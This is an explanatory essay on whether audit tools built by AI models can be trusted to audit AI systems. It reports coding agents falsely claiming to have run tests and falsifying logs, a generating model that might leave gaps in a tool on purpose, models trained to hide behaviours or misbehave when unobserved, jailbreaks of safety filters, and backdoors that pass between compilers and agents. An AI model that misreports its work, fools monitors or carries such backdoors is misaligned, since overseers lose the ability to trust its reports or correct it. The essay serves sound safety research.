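# Can Audit Tools Built by AI Systems Be Trusted to Audit AI Systems?

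## What it means for an AI system to build an audit tool

In an AI audit, the developer of an AI system or an outside party examines how the system behaves and whether it breaks the rules people have set for it. Auditors do most of this with tools, such as sets of test questions, programs that search logs, language models that score other models' answers, and filters that monitor a system while it runs. People used to write these tools themselves, but increasingly they describe in ordinary language what they want to catch, and a language model builds the tool.

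An audit tool is anything people use to test, grade or monitor an AI system, and the system being examined is the target. The specification describes what the tool should detect or measure. The generating model is the AI model that turns the specification into a tool. It may be closely related to the target, or even the same model, which is why much of the difficulty in trusting the tool arises.

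The example specification throughout is *flag any transcript in which the model says it ran tests that it did not run*. A transcript is the log of a work session by a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software for a user. It contains the agent's messages, the commands it issued and their output. The tests are small programs that developers keep to check that their code still works. A user who reads "all tests pass" may well release the code because of it.

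Agents do make such false reports. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used a model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions for "overselling", meaning reports that leave the user with too favorable an impression of the work, and found severe cases in 1.8% of them. The judging criteria include a case almost identical to the running example. If an agent claims that tests pass, the judge has to search the transcript for a test run and count the claim as unsupported if there is none.

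### One instruction, three kinds of tool

A generating model could answer the instruction with a short program that flags a transcript if the agent's messages to the user contain a phrase like "all tests pass" but none of its commands starts a test suite. The program would take very little compute to run and give the same verdict every time, and anyone who reads code could see why it flagged a transcript. But its accuracy would depend on its lists of phrases and test commands. It would miss an agent that skipped its tests and wrote "everything is green", and it would wrongly flag one that ran its tests through an oddly named script.

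*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) tried this form on a different job, grading how well documents answer a search query. Claude Opus 5.5 read the guidelines that human assessors follow and wrote Python programs to apply them, at a one-time cost of 17 to 49 cents per topic. On three of the seven document collections, the programs agreed with trained human assessors about as well as a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge did. A program for a query asking when the Salvation Army was founded contained the years 1865 and 1878, which appear nowhere in the grading guidelines. The tool therefore includes the generating model's own choice of what counts as evidence. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 forerunner, left even more to the model, using GPT-4o to produce the judging principles and keyword lists as well as the code. Search grading is less adversarial than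 auditing, because the author of a web page is not usually trying to get past this particular grader.

The generating model could instead write a prompt that instructs a language model to act as a judge. Transluce built its tool this way. The researchers gave Claude Fable a rough description of overselling, some finished rubrics for unrelated behaviours and a few annotated transcripts. Fable drafted a definition, a step-by-step procedure, worked examples and an output format. The researchers rewrote parts by hand, and Claude Opus 5 applied the resulting rubric. A judge like this can recognise "everything is green" as a claim about tests, and it can excuse an agent that adds "I did not run the browser tests". But every transcript requires a model call, and the same judge may reach a different verdict on a second reading. The rubric includes a "tough call" mark for transcripts on which repeated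 judging would split about evenly.

Some models are built specifically for this kind of judging. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models with downloadable weights that take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. An auditor supplies the policy at the time of use, and so can paste in the sentence about unrun tests, look at some verdicts, and reword it the same afternoon. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger model's score on an internal test as 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking. The test is strict, because the model sees several policies at once and scores only if it gets all of them right. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. An auditor therefore can't be sure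 that a sensible explanation describes the rule the model applied.

When the tool is a classifier, the specification is no longer visible in it. The generating model writes a few thousand invented transcripts, some with a false claim about tests and some without, and the developer trains a small model to tell them apart. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that learn from model-written examples of allowed and forbidden content, are built this way. In the traditional version, people collect the examples. OpenAI points out that the traditional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. If all the invented transcripts with false claims are written in a boastful tone, the classifier may learn to flag boasting. Changing the rule requires retraining. Classifiers remain popular because they are fast and cheap to run,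 and OpenAI acknowledges that one trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

### What has to be right

Whatever form the tool takes, anyone who acts on its flagging of a transcript relies on the specification, the model that generated the tool, the tool itself, the infrastructure that runs it, and the records it reads.

Specifications leave more open than they seem to. For example, a specification may not settle whether an agent can say it "ran the tests" if it ran one out of two hundred, or if it ran them all and then edited the code again. Such choices can outweigh everything else in a measurement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, and reported that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating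 counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (De Wynter, 2026) notes that poorly developed rubrics make people's judgements unreliable too.

The model that writes the tool fills any gaps in the specification, so both its competence and its motives matter. The tool itself also needs checking, because an able and honest model can still write a buggy program. When the tool is a prompt, it also includes the judge model that reads the prompt, so an auditor who switches to a cheaper judge has changed the tool even if the prompt stays the same.

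The machinery is the software that splits up the transcripts, feeds them in and stores the verdicts. If it drops the end of long transcripts, it also drops any tests the agent ran there, and an agent that truthfully reported those tests appears to have lied. Small mismatches in format also matter. According to its model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* will not work correctly outside the message format OpenAI trained it on.

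The records can be false even when the other four are fine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had falsified small parts of the log by making one command appear in place of another. An agent with that ability could log a test run that never happened, and a tool that reads only the log would have no way to detect it.

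### Counting a tool's mistakes

Two numbers describe how often a tool gets it wrong. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags. Specificity is the share of innocent cases that it passes. Here are invented but plausible results for 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 really do contain a false claim about tests:

| | Tool flags it | Tool passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about tests | 18 | 2 | 20 |
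| No false claim | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and specificity is 931 out of 980, or 95%. Even with these high rates, nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms, because only 20 of the 1,000 transcripts should be flagged. Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide, since a tool that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

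The table also shows why an auditor shouldn't report the raw share of flags. It is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians worked out in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is 0.017 ÷ 0.85, which gives the original 2%. But someone has to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and measuring them takes transcripts that people have labelled by hand, a lot of them if the misconduct is rare. If the tool's specificity were 93.3% instead of 95%, it would flag 67 of 1,000 transcripts even if none contained a violation. Telling those two specificities apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly 600 hand-labelled transcripts without violations.

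The error figures also may not carry over from one target to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish both figures and justify any calibration shared across models. A judge tuned on one agent's way of reporting may well fail to recognize another's.

Transluce focused mostly on avoiding false alarms. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against every severe rating the judge gave, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements. They also compared the judge's ratings with a small hand-labelled set, but the work provides much less evidence about how many severe cases the judge missed. The 1.8% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

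### Three ways to go wrong

Go back to the program that doesn't recognise "everything is green". There are at least three stories about how the gap got there.

The generating model may have omitted the phrase by mistake, and such mistakes are common. *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking* (2024), a study of model-written test questions, found wrong answer keys, missing answer choices and convoluted questions. Developers can correct these mistakes through ordinary testing, by running the tool on cases whose correct verdict is already known and fixing any errors they find.

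An auditor might also have three models write three programs, only for all three to leave the phrase out. This is a shared error, and the tools' agreement hides it. Agichtein and colleagues found a mild version of this problem. Programs that Opus 5.5 wrote independently for the same topic made different mistakes, but they also tended to grade too high. Averaging three programs cancels the differing mistakes but keeps the shared bias, so the method also rounds the average down. When nobody knows the direction of the bias, the auditor needs makers that differ enough to be biased in different directions, and some evidence that they are.

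The third explanation is deliberate distortion, in which the generating model left the phrase out on purpose so that a target it favours could pass. Ordinary testing is a weak remedy because the model can build a tool that works on everything except the cases it is protecting. The auditor has to limit what a suspect model gets to build, or examine the tool closely enough to find the gap. *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking* speculated that deceptive models might one day write easy questions, or plant hints in the answer choices, to help other models pass. Distortion is also hard to tell from a mistake from the outside. METR's investigators found one AI analyst's account of an agent's conduct substantially misleading, but saw no specific evidence that it was intentional.

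### How models came to build the tools, and why people let them

AI systems first became widely used to build audit tools as writers of test questions. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which included an Anthropic dataset of some 24,500 multiple-choice questions about traits such as the wish for power or wealth. People wrote about a third of them. Language models wrote the rest, and crowd workers spot-checked the results. Two years later, *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking* compared the human-written and model-written questions, which covered the same topics. On the power-seeking questions, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer 25% of the time when people had written the questions and 88% of the time when a model had. Across all topics, its average gap between the two sets was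 23 percentage points. The average gap fell to two or three points when a newer model wrote the questions and was steered towards the topics people had chosen. A model grading both original sets for quality scored the human set lower, so the gap doesn't show that the human-written questions were the sound ones.

By 2025 and 2026, models were building whole audit pipelines. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), for example, models turn a description of a behaviour into scenarios, play the user, and judge the transcripts.

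The most obvious reason to delegate audit work to AI is volume. For its investigation, METR had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and only days on site. It used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as "often-unreliable". Speed also matters, because tests go out of date when their questions leak into the training data of later models or when models become too capable for them. A test suite that takes months to build may be outdated by the time it is finished. Anthropic says that researchers needed only a few days to design and generate four new suites with Bloom.

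None of this settles who audits the auditor, as Shark puts it in *AI auditing AI*. There are four main views. The first is that a tool should be judged by its results on cases with known answers, regardless of who built it. The second is that a tool deserves no more trust than the model that made it. The third is that independent makers should build the same tool separately, to see where the resulting verdicts differ. The fourth is that the finished tool itself should be verified, so that it no longer matters who made it.

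## The view that a tool should be judged by its test results

A pharmacist checks a balance by putting reference weights on it and reading the display. If the reading is right for every weight in the set, it doesn't matter who built the balance. On the first view, audit tools should be judged the same way. An auditor should test the tool on transcripts whose correct verdicts are already known, count its mistakes, and rely on it as far as the count justifies. The correction formula for flag rates fits this view, since it needs the tool's sensitivity and specificity and has no term for who made it.

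The approach also spares the auditor from having to read the tool and guess at the motives of the model that generated it, both of which are hard to do well. Even a poor tool can be useful once somebody has measured its errors. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) notes that when a judge has to pick the better of two answers, one that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the auditor can reverse its verdicts. Li also tested large panels of automatic judges on four collections of answer pairs with known winners. Keeping every judge and using labelled examples to correct the panel's combined verdict gave better probability estimates than keeping only the five most accurate judges. But this works only if a judge's errors stay the same from one set of cases to the next.

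The known answers can come from people who label real transcripts or from faults the auditor plants. Planting a fault is easy for the specification about unrun tests. The auditor takes an honest transcript in which the agent ran its tests and deletes the run from the log, which makes the agent's closing claim false. Researchers can also plant a fault in a whole model, creating what is called a model organism. They train or instruct the model to have a particular fault and then see whether an audit finds it.

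### Bloom and its ten quirks

Anthropic's Bloom has been through both kinds of test. It turns a description of a behaviour into a measurement in four stages. In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and any example transcripts, then describes what to measure and how the behaviour tends to appear. In the ideation stage, it invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the target. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and simulates the output of any software the target tries to use, and the conversation continues until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour, and a second model summarises the set. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

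To check the Bloom pipeline, Gupta and colleagues took ten quirks, such as flattery and an urge to defend inanimate objects. For each quirk, they instructed a Claude model to show it, gave no such instruction to an otherwise identical model, and ran 50 conversations with each, three times over. They hid the instruction from the models that ran and judged the conversations. Bloom gave the quirky model clearly higher scores for every quirk except self-promotion. When the researchers read those transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one, so there was no difference to detect. The failed result came from their mistaken assumption that the ordinary model didn't have the quirk.

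Nine out of ten is a less demanding result than it sounds. Bloom looked for each quirk using the same text that instructed the model to show it, so the planted fault matched the specification exactly. Telling two sets of 50 conversations apart is also easier than judging individual transcripts correctly. A judge that caught 60% of real cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would easily separate the two models, but few auditors would want to act on its individual verdicts.

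The second check tested the judge directly. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts exactly as the people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus could easily be anywhere between about 0.75 and 0.92. Rank correlation also compares only the order of the scores, so a judge that scored every transcript two points too low would still get a 1, even though many violations would fall below the cutoff of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked at low, medium and high scores separately, and found that Opus and the human scorers agreed best on the low and high ones.

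They also say that the two leading judges probably did well partly because the team had refined its prompts on those models' mistakes. The 40 hand-scored transcripts came after that work was finished, so the 0.86 doesn't only reflect performance on the examples used to refine the prompts. But it applies to one judge with prompts fitted to it. An auditor who uses another model has to measure again, especially since changing the model that runs the conversations can also shift the results a lot.

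The results also don't cover every use an auditor might have for Bloom. Gupta and colleagues warn that it is less suitable for checking whether code works or whether an agent really finished a task. Bloom makes up the output of the target's software, so the claim "all tests pass" would refer to tests that exist only in the conversation. Nine good results on personality quirks provide little evidence of how Bloom would handle such a claim.

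### How much a clean result proves

A tool that catches all 40 known violations in a test could still have a true miss rate well above zero. If the tool misses a share *m* of all violations, the chance that it catches all 40 is (1 − *m*)⁴⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 7%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 7%. If the tool had missed one of the 40, the limit would be about 11%.

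| Known violations, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and model-written cases often aren't. At one diversity setting, for example, Bloom's 50 test conversations consist of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. If the tool handles all the variations on a scenario alike, the relevant row of the table is closer to 10 than to 50. The calculation also assumes that the labels are right and that the people who wrote them didn't change their criteria.

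An auditor who wants to know how common a violation is needs the correction formula instead. For a tool with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, as in the earlier example, a flag rate of 7% implies a true rate of about 2.4%. The formula treats the two error rates as known, but in practice they are estimated from a limited set of labelled cases. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this. Suppose the tool has read 10,000 transcripts, and the auditor estimated its error rates from 40 known violations and 200 known innocent transcripts. The 95% interval around the 2.4% then runs from zero to 5.5%, so the auditor can't say that there were any violations. Using 2,000 innocent transcripts instead of 200 narrows the interval to between 1.1% and 3.7%, while using 400 violations instead of 40, still with 200 innocent transcripts, lowers its upper end only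 to 5.4%.

When nearly all the transcripts in an audit are innocent, a small error in the estimate of the tool's specificity changes the number of false alarms by more than the total number of real violations. Lee and colleagues use this imbalance to save labelling effort. The auditor first labels a pilot set, perhaps ten violations and ten innocent transcripts, and roughly estimates both error rates. The auditor then divides the remaining labelling between the two kinds to make the interval around the estimated rate as narrow as possible. This plan works for estimating a rate, but not for showing that the tool rarely misses violations, because only tests on known violations can show that.

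Their correction also remains unbiased when violations are much more common in the test set than in the transcripts under audit, as they nearly always are when the auditor has planted them. Several rival methods are biased in that case, although some of them give narrower intervals when the two sets are alike. The correction does require the tool to make errors at the same rate on both sets. Where the error rate depends on something visible, such as the length of the response, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring and correcting each group separately, but auditors can do this only for differences they have thought of.

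Statistical correction doesn't make a mediocre judge worth using, either. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for its corrected verdicts to give a more precise answer than human labels alone, given the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between model answers, none of the judges they examined was accurate enough to make using a judge clearly better.

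### Missed violations against false alarms

A tool's sensitivity and specificity also depend on how it is set up. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases. The cases come in pairs, with one response that contains misbehaviour and one that doesn't for each task. The models missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates. Many of the 22 were cheap models from 2025, so the error rates are out of date, but there is no obvious reason for the trade-off to have disappeared.

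The wording of the prompt also changed the balance between misses and false alarms. When Yang and colleagues required the monitor to quote evidence for any accusation, it missed fewer open breaches of safety rules, but false alarms on those tasks rose sharply. They suspect that a monitor told to find a quotable passage tends to find one. Requiring quotes helped little with subtler misconduct, where a hint in the question had swayed the model's reasoning, probably because no single passage revealed the problem.

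The best balance between missed violations and false flags depends on how common violations are. Half of the cases in the benchmark are violations. Suppose instead that only 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a false claim about tests. A monitor that misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of innocent transcripts would produce 18 correct flags and 196 false ones. A monitor that misses 40% and wrongly flags 2% would produce 12 correct flags and about 20 false ones. A team with two people to read the flags might reasonably prefer the second monitor, even though it misses many more violations and a safety team would usually care most about misses.

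The benchmark probably overstates how well the monitors perform in its hardest category, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task. Yang and colleagues kept a case in this category only if two experts agreed that it was a violation and a clearly innocent counterpart could be found. This makes the labels reliable but excludes borderline cases, which are presumably harder for monitors to classify.

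### Filters that people were paid to break

Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters trained on model-written examples, are the closest thing to a full trial of this view. They read what users send to a model and what the model writes back, and block dangerous material about weapons. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the team started with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution". A model that lacked the usual training to refuse requests then wrote requests on those topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. The examples were also translated and rephrased, and some were disguised as attacks. The first filters were themselves versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. That close relationship would worry someone who holds the second view, but someone who judges a tool by its test results would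 look for people who will try hard to break the filters.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on serious attempts, and nobody got adequate answers to all ten test questions. The prototype defense also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more than the unguarded model, and it cut the success rate of a set of machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Of those attacks, 5,681 used techniques that the developers had kept out of the training data.

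Then Anthropic opened the improved version to the public for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post on the same project, reports that 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak, so a five-day test would have missed these failures.

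*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a newer version of the filters. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in an implementation of the older design over 695,000 attempts, and one in the new system over 198,000 attempts and about 1,700 hours. The new system blocked only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It is probably stronger, but the counts are too small to establish that. At the older system's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and chance alone would then produce one or none about 12% of the time.

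A footnote in the same paper may matter more than any of the counts. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak in one intermediate version of the filter, but experts outside the bounty programme found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The filter was the same, so the result depended on who was testing it.

Someone who judges a tool by its test results may be relying on a second tool to produce them. In the trial, Anthropic used another AI-built tool to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Models wrote a marking scheme for each question, and a model applied it. Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring attackers had mostly exploited the marking rather than beaten the filter, and they judged the marking to be the weakest part of the system. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces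 of text) after the filter had flagged the answer. In the public demonstration, the automatic grader declined to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one of the questions.

### Planted faults and unknown ones

The main objection to this view is that auditors can plant only the faults that somebody has thought of. A tool might catch every one of the transcripts with the test run deleted. But a real agent might write a test file that checks nothing, run it, and truthfully report that everything passed. The tool's perfect score on the deleted test runs doesn't show whether it would catch this.

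A tool's test results can depend on how a fault was planted, even when the fault itself is the same. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. An investigating agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied prompts for the target, raised this to 58%. The rate with this tool was 86.6% among models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder of two kinds of training against confession. The tool's advantage was modest among models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared when they had also had the tougher training against confession.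 An auditor who had tested the tool only on the first group would have reported a detection rate far too high for the others.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools that produced good evidence when tested alone didn't help the agent. The agent sometimes used them too little, failed to separate their useful output from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Auditors should therefore test the complete system that will do the audit, including the agent and all its tools.

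Some model organisms are easy to catch. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compared models with planted biases and found that those that put the bias into words more often were caught more often by an auditing agent, with a rank correlation of 0.79. For this comparison, the agent could only converse with the models. A misaligned model with any skill at hiding would presumably voice its misalignment less often.

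Some faults, at the other extreme, show only in particular circumstances. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when told in their instructions that nobody would review the answers. They then tried ten prompting techniques on these models and on five harmless counterparts, collecting 100 responses for each technique and model. The faulty models showed signs of the fault no more often than the harmless ones. A little extra training did separate them. When the researchers trained both kinds on blatant examples of the fault and let only a small part of the network change, the model that already had the fault learned it faster.

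Kane and colleagues found the same pattern in a fault that nobody had planted, one similar to the running example. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. Their test prompts did not trigger this behavior, although a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that do. After training 5% of the adjustable parameters on examples of the false claim, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found, it reached 0%. The method is still at an early stage, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses a fault or raises a false alarm. It also needs examples of the fault, so it can find a known fault in unknown circumstances, which is useful, but it can't find a fault that nobody has imagined.

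Holders of the first view can reasonably reply that developers can widen tests whenever a new kind of failure comes to light, and can keep some tests secret so that nobody tunes a tool to pass them. Developers already do both. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to Petri, a companion to Bloom that explores a model's behaviour more broadly, along with measures to stop models from noticing that they are being tested. Anthropic has since combined the two tools and written an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and software that the target has in real use. Cunningham and colleagues tested their filters on attacks by people whose earlier attempts were not in the training data. Keeping the test separate takes discipline, though. When the researchers combined two filters, they chose the weighting that did best on the test set they also used to report the result, although equal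 weights did almost as well.

Keeping a test secret works well against tools fitted to it, but widening the test works less well against unknown kinds of violation, as the other half of *AutoMonitor-Bench* suggests. Yang and colleagues trained a small model as a monitor on examples of insecure code and similar violations. On new cases of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, so a test limited to those cases would have made it look excellent. But it missed 86% of cases where code exploited loopholes in the task. After training on the full collection of 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of the loophole cases, compared with 49% before any training.

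Developers could use this kind of failure to estimate roughly how a tool will cope with unfamiliar faults. They could hold back one whole family of faults while building the tool, test on it only at the end, and measure the drop in sensitivity. That drop is a better guide than results from another thousand cases of a familiar kind. Paying outsiders to try to make the tool fail is better still, because they don't share the developers' assumptions about where to look.

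Both methods assume that a tool's gaps are accidental. If the model that built the tool left a gap on purpose, it could have chosen one that tests are unlikely to reveal.

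## The view that a tool is no more trustworthy than its maker

Suppose an auditor suspects a model of lying about its tests and asks that same model to write a program to catch the lies. Some people would refuse to rely on the program, however well it did on transcripts with known answers. Their best-known argument comes from computer security and is about compilers.

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write and read, into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Hardly anyone reads binaries. Many compilers are self-hosting, meaning they are written in the language they translate and can produce new versions of themselves. Developers build the fifth version of such a compiler by running its source code through the fourth. Each version therefore depends on the one before it, including anything in the old binary that the old source code doesn't show.

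### The compiler that hides its own back door

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in three steps how to abuse this dependence.

He began with a puzzle from college, to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The solution is to store most of the program's text inside the program as data and print it twice, once as data and once as code. Such a program can also carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with itself.

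Next, Thompson showed how a compiler can retain information that its source code no longer contains. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and he imagined adding `\v` for a vertical tab. The natural way to do this is to define `\v` as `\v` in the compiler's source, but the existing compiler doesn't recognize that symbol and rejects the source. So the programmer writes the character's numeric code, 11, instead, then compiles the source and installs the result. The new compiler recognizes `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`. The number is then gone from the source, and every later compiler gets it from the compiler binary that built it.

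Thompson then used both tricks to plant a back door, a hidden way into a system. He changed the compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and mistranslate it, so that the resulting program accepted a password Thompson had chosen as well as the user's real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which recognised the compiler's own source code and used the self-copying program to insert both changes into the new binary. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary and deleted both changes from the source.

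After that, a reviewer could read every line of the login program and the compiler and correctly find nothing wrong with either. The corrupted compiler adds the back door when it translates the login program's source into the instructions the computer runs, and it corrupts any new compiler it builds from clean source. For *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, Cox (2023) got the original code from Thompson, 99 lines plus a 20-line script, and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix. The clean compiler source produced a 10,724-byte binary when built with an uncorrupted compiler, and a 12,918-byte binary containing the back door when built with the corrupted one. Cox could then log in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih". Thompson had written the code to do nothing when a programmer asked to see the compiler's intermediate output, where the changes would have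 shown.

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. In an AI audit, the specification corresponds to the source code, the generating model to the compiler, and the audit tool to the compiler's output. An auditor can read the specification about unrun tests, find it sound, and still receive a tool that overlooks one kind of false claim. If developers then use the tool to choose training data or approve the next model, the gap may help produce a model that leaves the same gap in the next tool. The security expert Bruce Schneier has drawn the same comparison for training in general. Herb Sutter's *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”* (2025) quotes him arguing that further training preserves back doors and that each phase compounds the compromises of earlier phases.

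### Coding agents that build coding agents

Thompson's attack needs a program that helps build its own successor, and AI systems can now do this. For *The Coding Agent Bootstrap* (2026), Martin Monperrus had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. He gave the specification to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which produced a working Python program that needed no changes. He then gave the same specification to the new agent, and it built another one.

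The experiment shows that a specification of a couple of pages in ordinary language is enough for one agent to produce a second that can produce a third. Monperrus calls the two generated agents equivalent, meaning that they pass the same tests against the specification. Thompson's login program would also pass the same tests as one without the backdoor, unless a tester typed "codenih". Two agents could behave identically in every test and still differ in how they report a failure or what they write to a log, and the 926-word specification leaves a lot of such behaviour open. Monperrus concludes that reviewing the agent means auditing its specification, but that audit would not examine those differences.

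The experiment rebuilt only the coding agent's program, which sends requests to a language model that generates the code. The closest thing to Thompson's corrupted binary is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and rebuilding the program doesn't change them. A back door in the weights would therefore remain after any number of rebuilds.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether corruption can pass down a line of agents. They took three research agents that score themselves on practice tasks and then rewrite their own instructions or tools to do better. The researchers supplied poisoned practice tasks, which an agent could pass only by leaving out a standard security check. Two of the agents rewrote their instructions to omit the check, and their later versions also omitted it on ordinary tasks, in all 30 answers from every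 poisoned run. The third agent became vulnerable only after the researchers changed its internal instructions to encourage the kind of self-modification they wanted to study.

When Roesner and Kohno let the three corrupted agents continue to develop on clean practice tasks, at least 28 of every 30 answers were still insecure. General security tasks didn't help much either. Only tasks designed with knowledge of the particular fault helped much, and they removed it completely from just one agent. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for is much worse off than one who does, which is also the problem with using planted faults to test audit tools.

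### Traits that pass through meaningless data

People can at least read a coding agent's instructions and code, but a trained classifier has no equivalent for them to read. There is also evidence that one model can pass a trait to another through training data, even if no one reading that data would find the trait.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format, and train a "student" model on them. The student never sees the instruction, but it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

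The important condition is that teacher and student share a base model, the network that developers adapt into different versions. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a second copy of Qwen on the first model's answers to unrelated questions. Its letter-counting score rose from 27% to as much as 60%, while a model from a different family, trained on the same kind of answers, stayed at about 9%.

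*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls pushes the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers acquires much the same push, and because it is built on the same network, the push also makes it favour owls. In another network, the same concept corresponds to a different direction. Cancelling the push while the teacher was writing its numbers removed nearly all of the effect. This probably isn't the whole mechanism, since Dubiński and colleagues found that a single such push could not fully reproduce the skills their students had learned.

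Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained the whole network, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues found that training the whole network does pass on the trait if there is enough data. When they used 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, the student named the cat 3% of the time with full training and 87% of the time with the most restricted form of LoRA. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. The same data can therefore be nearly harmless in one training run but not in another, and an auditor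 who inspects only the data can't tell which will happen.

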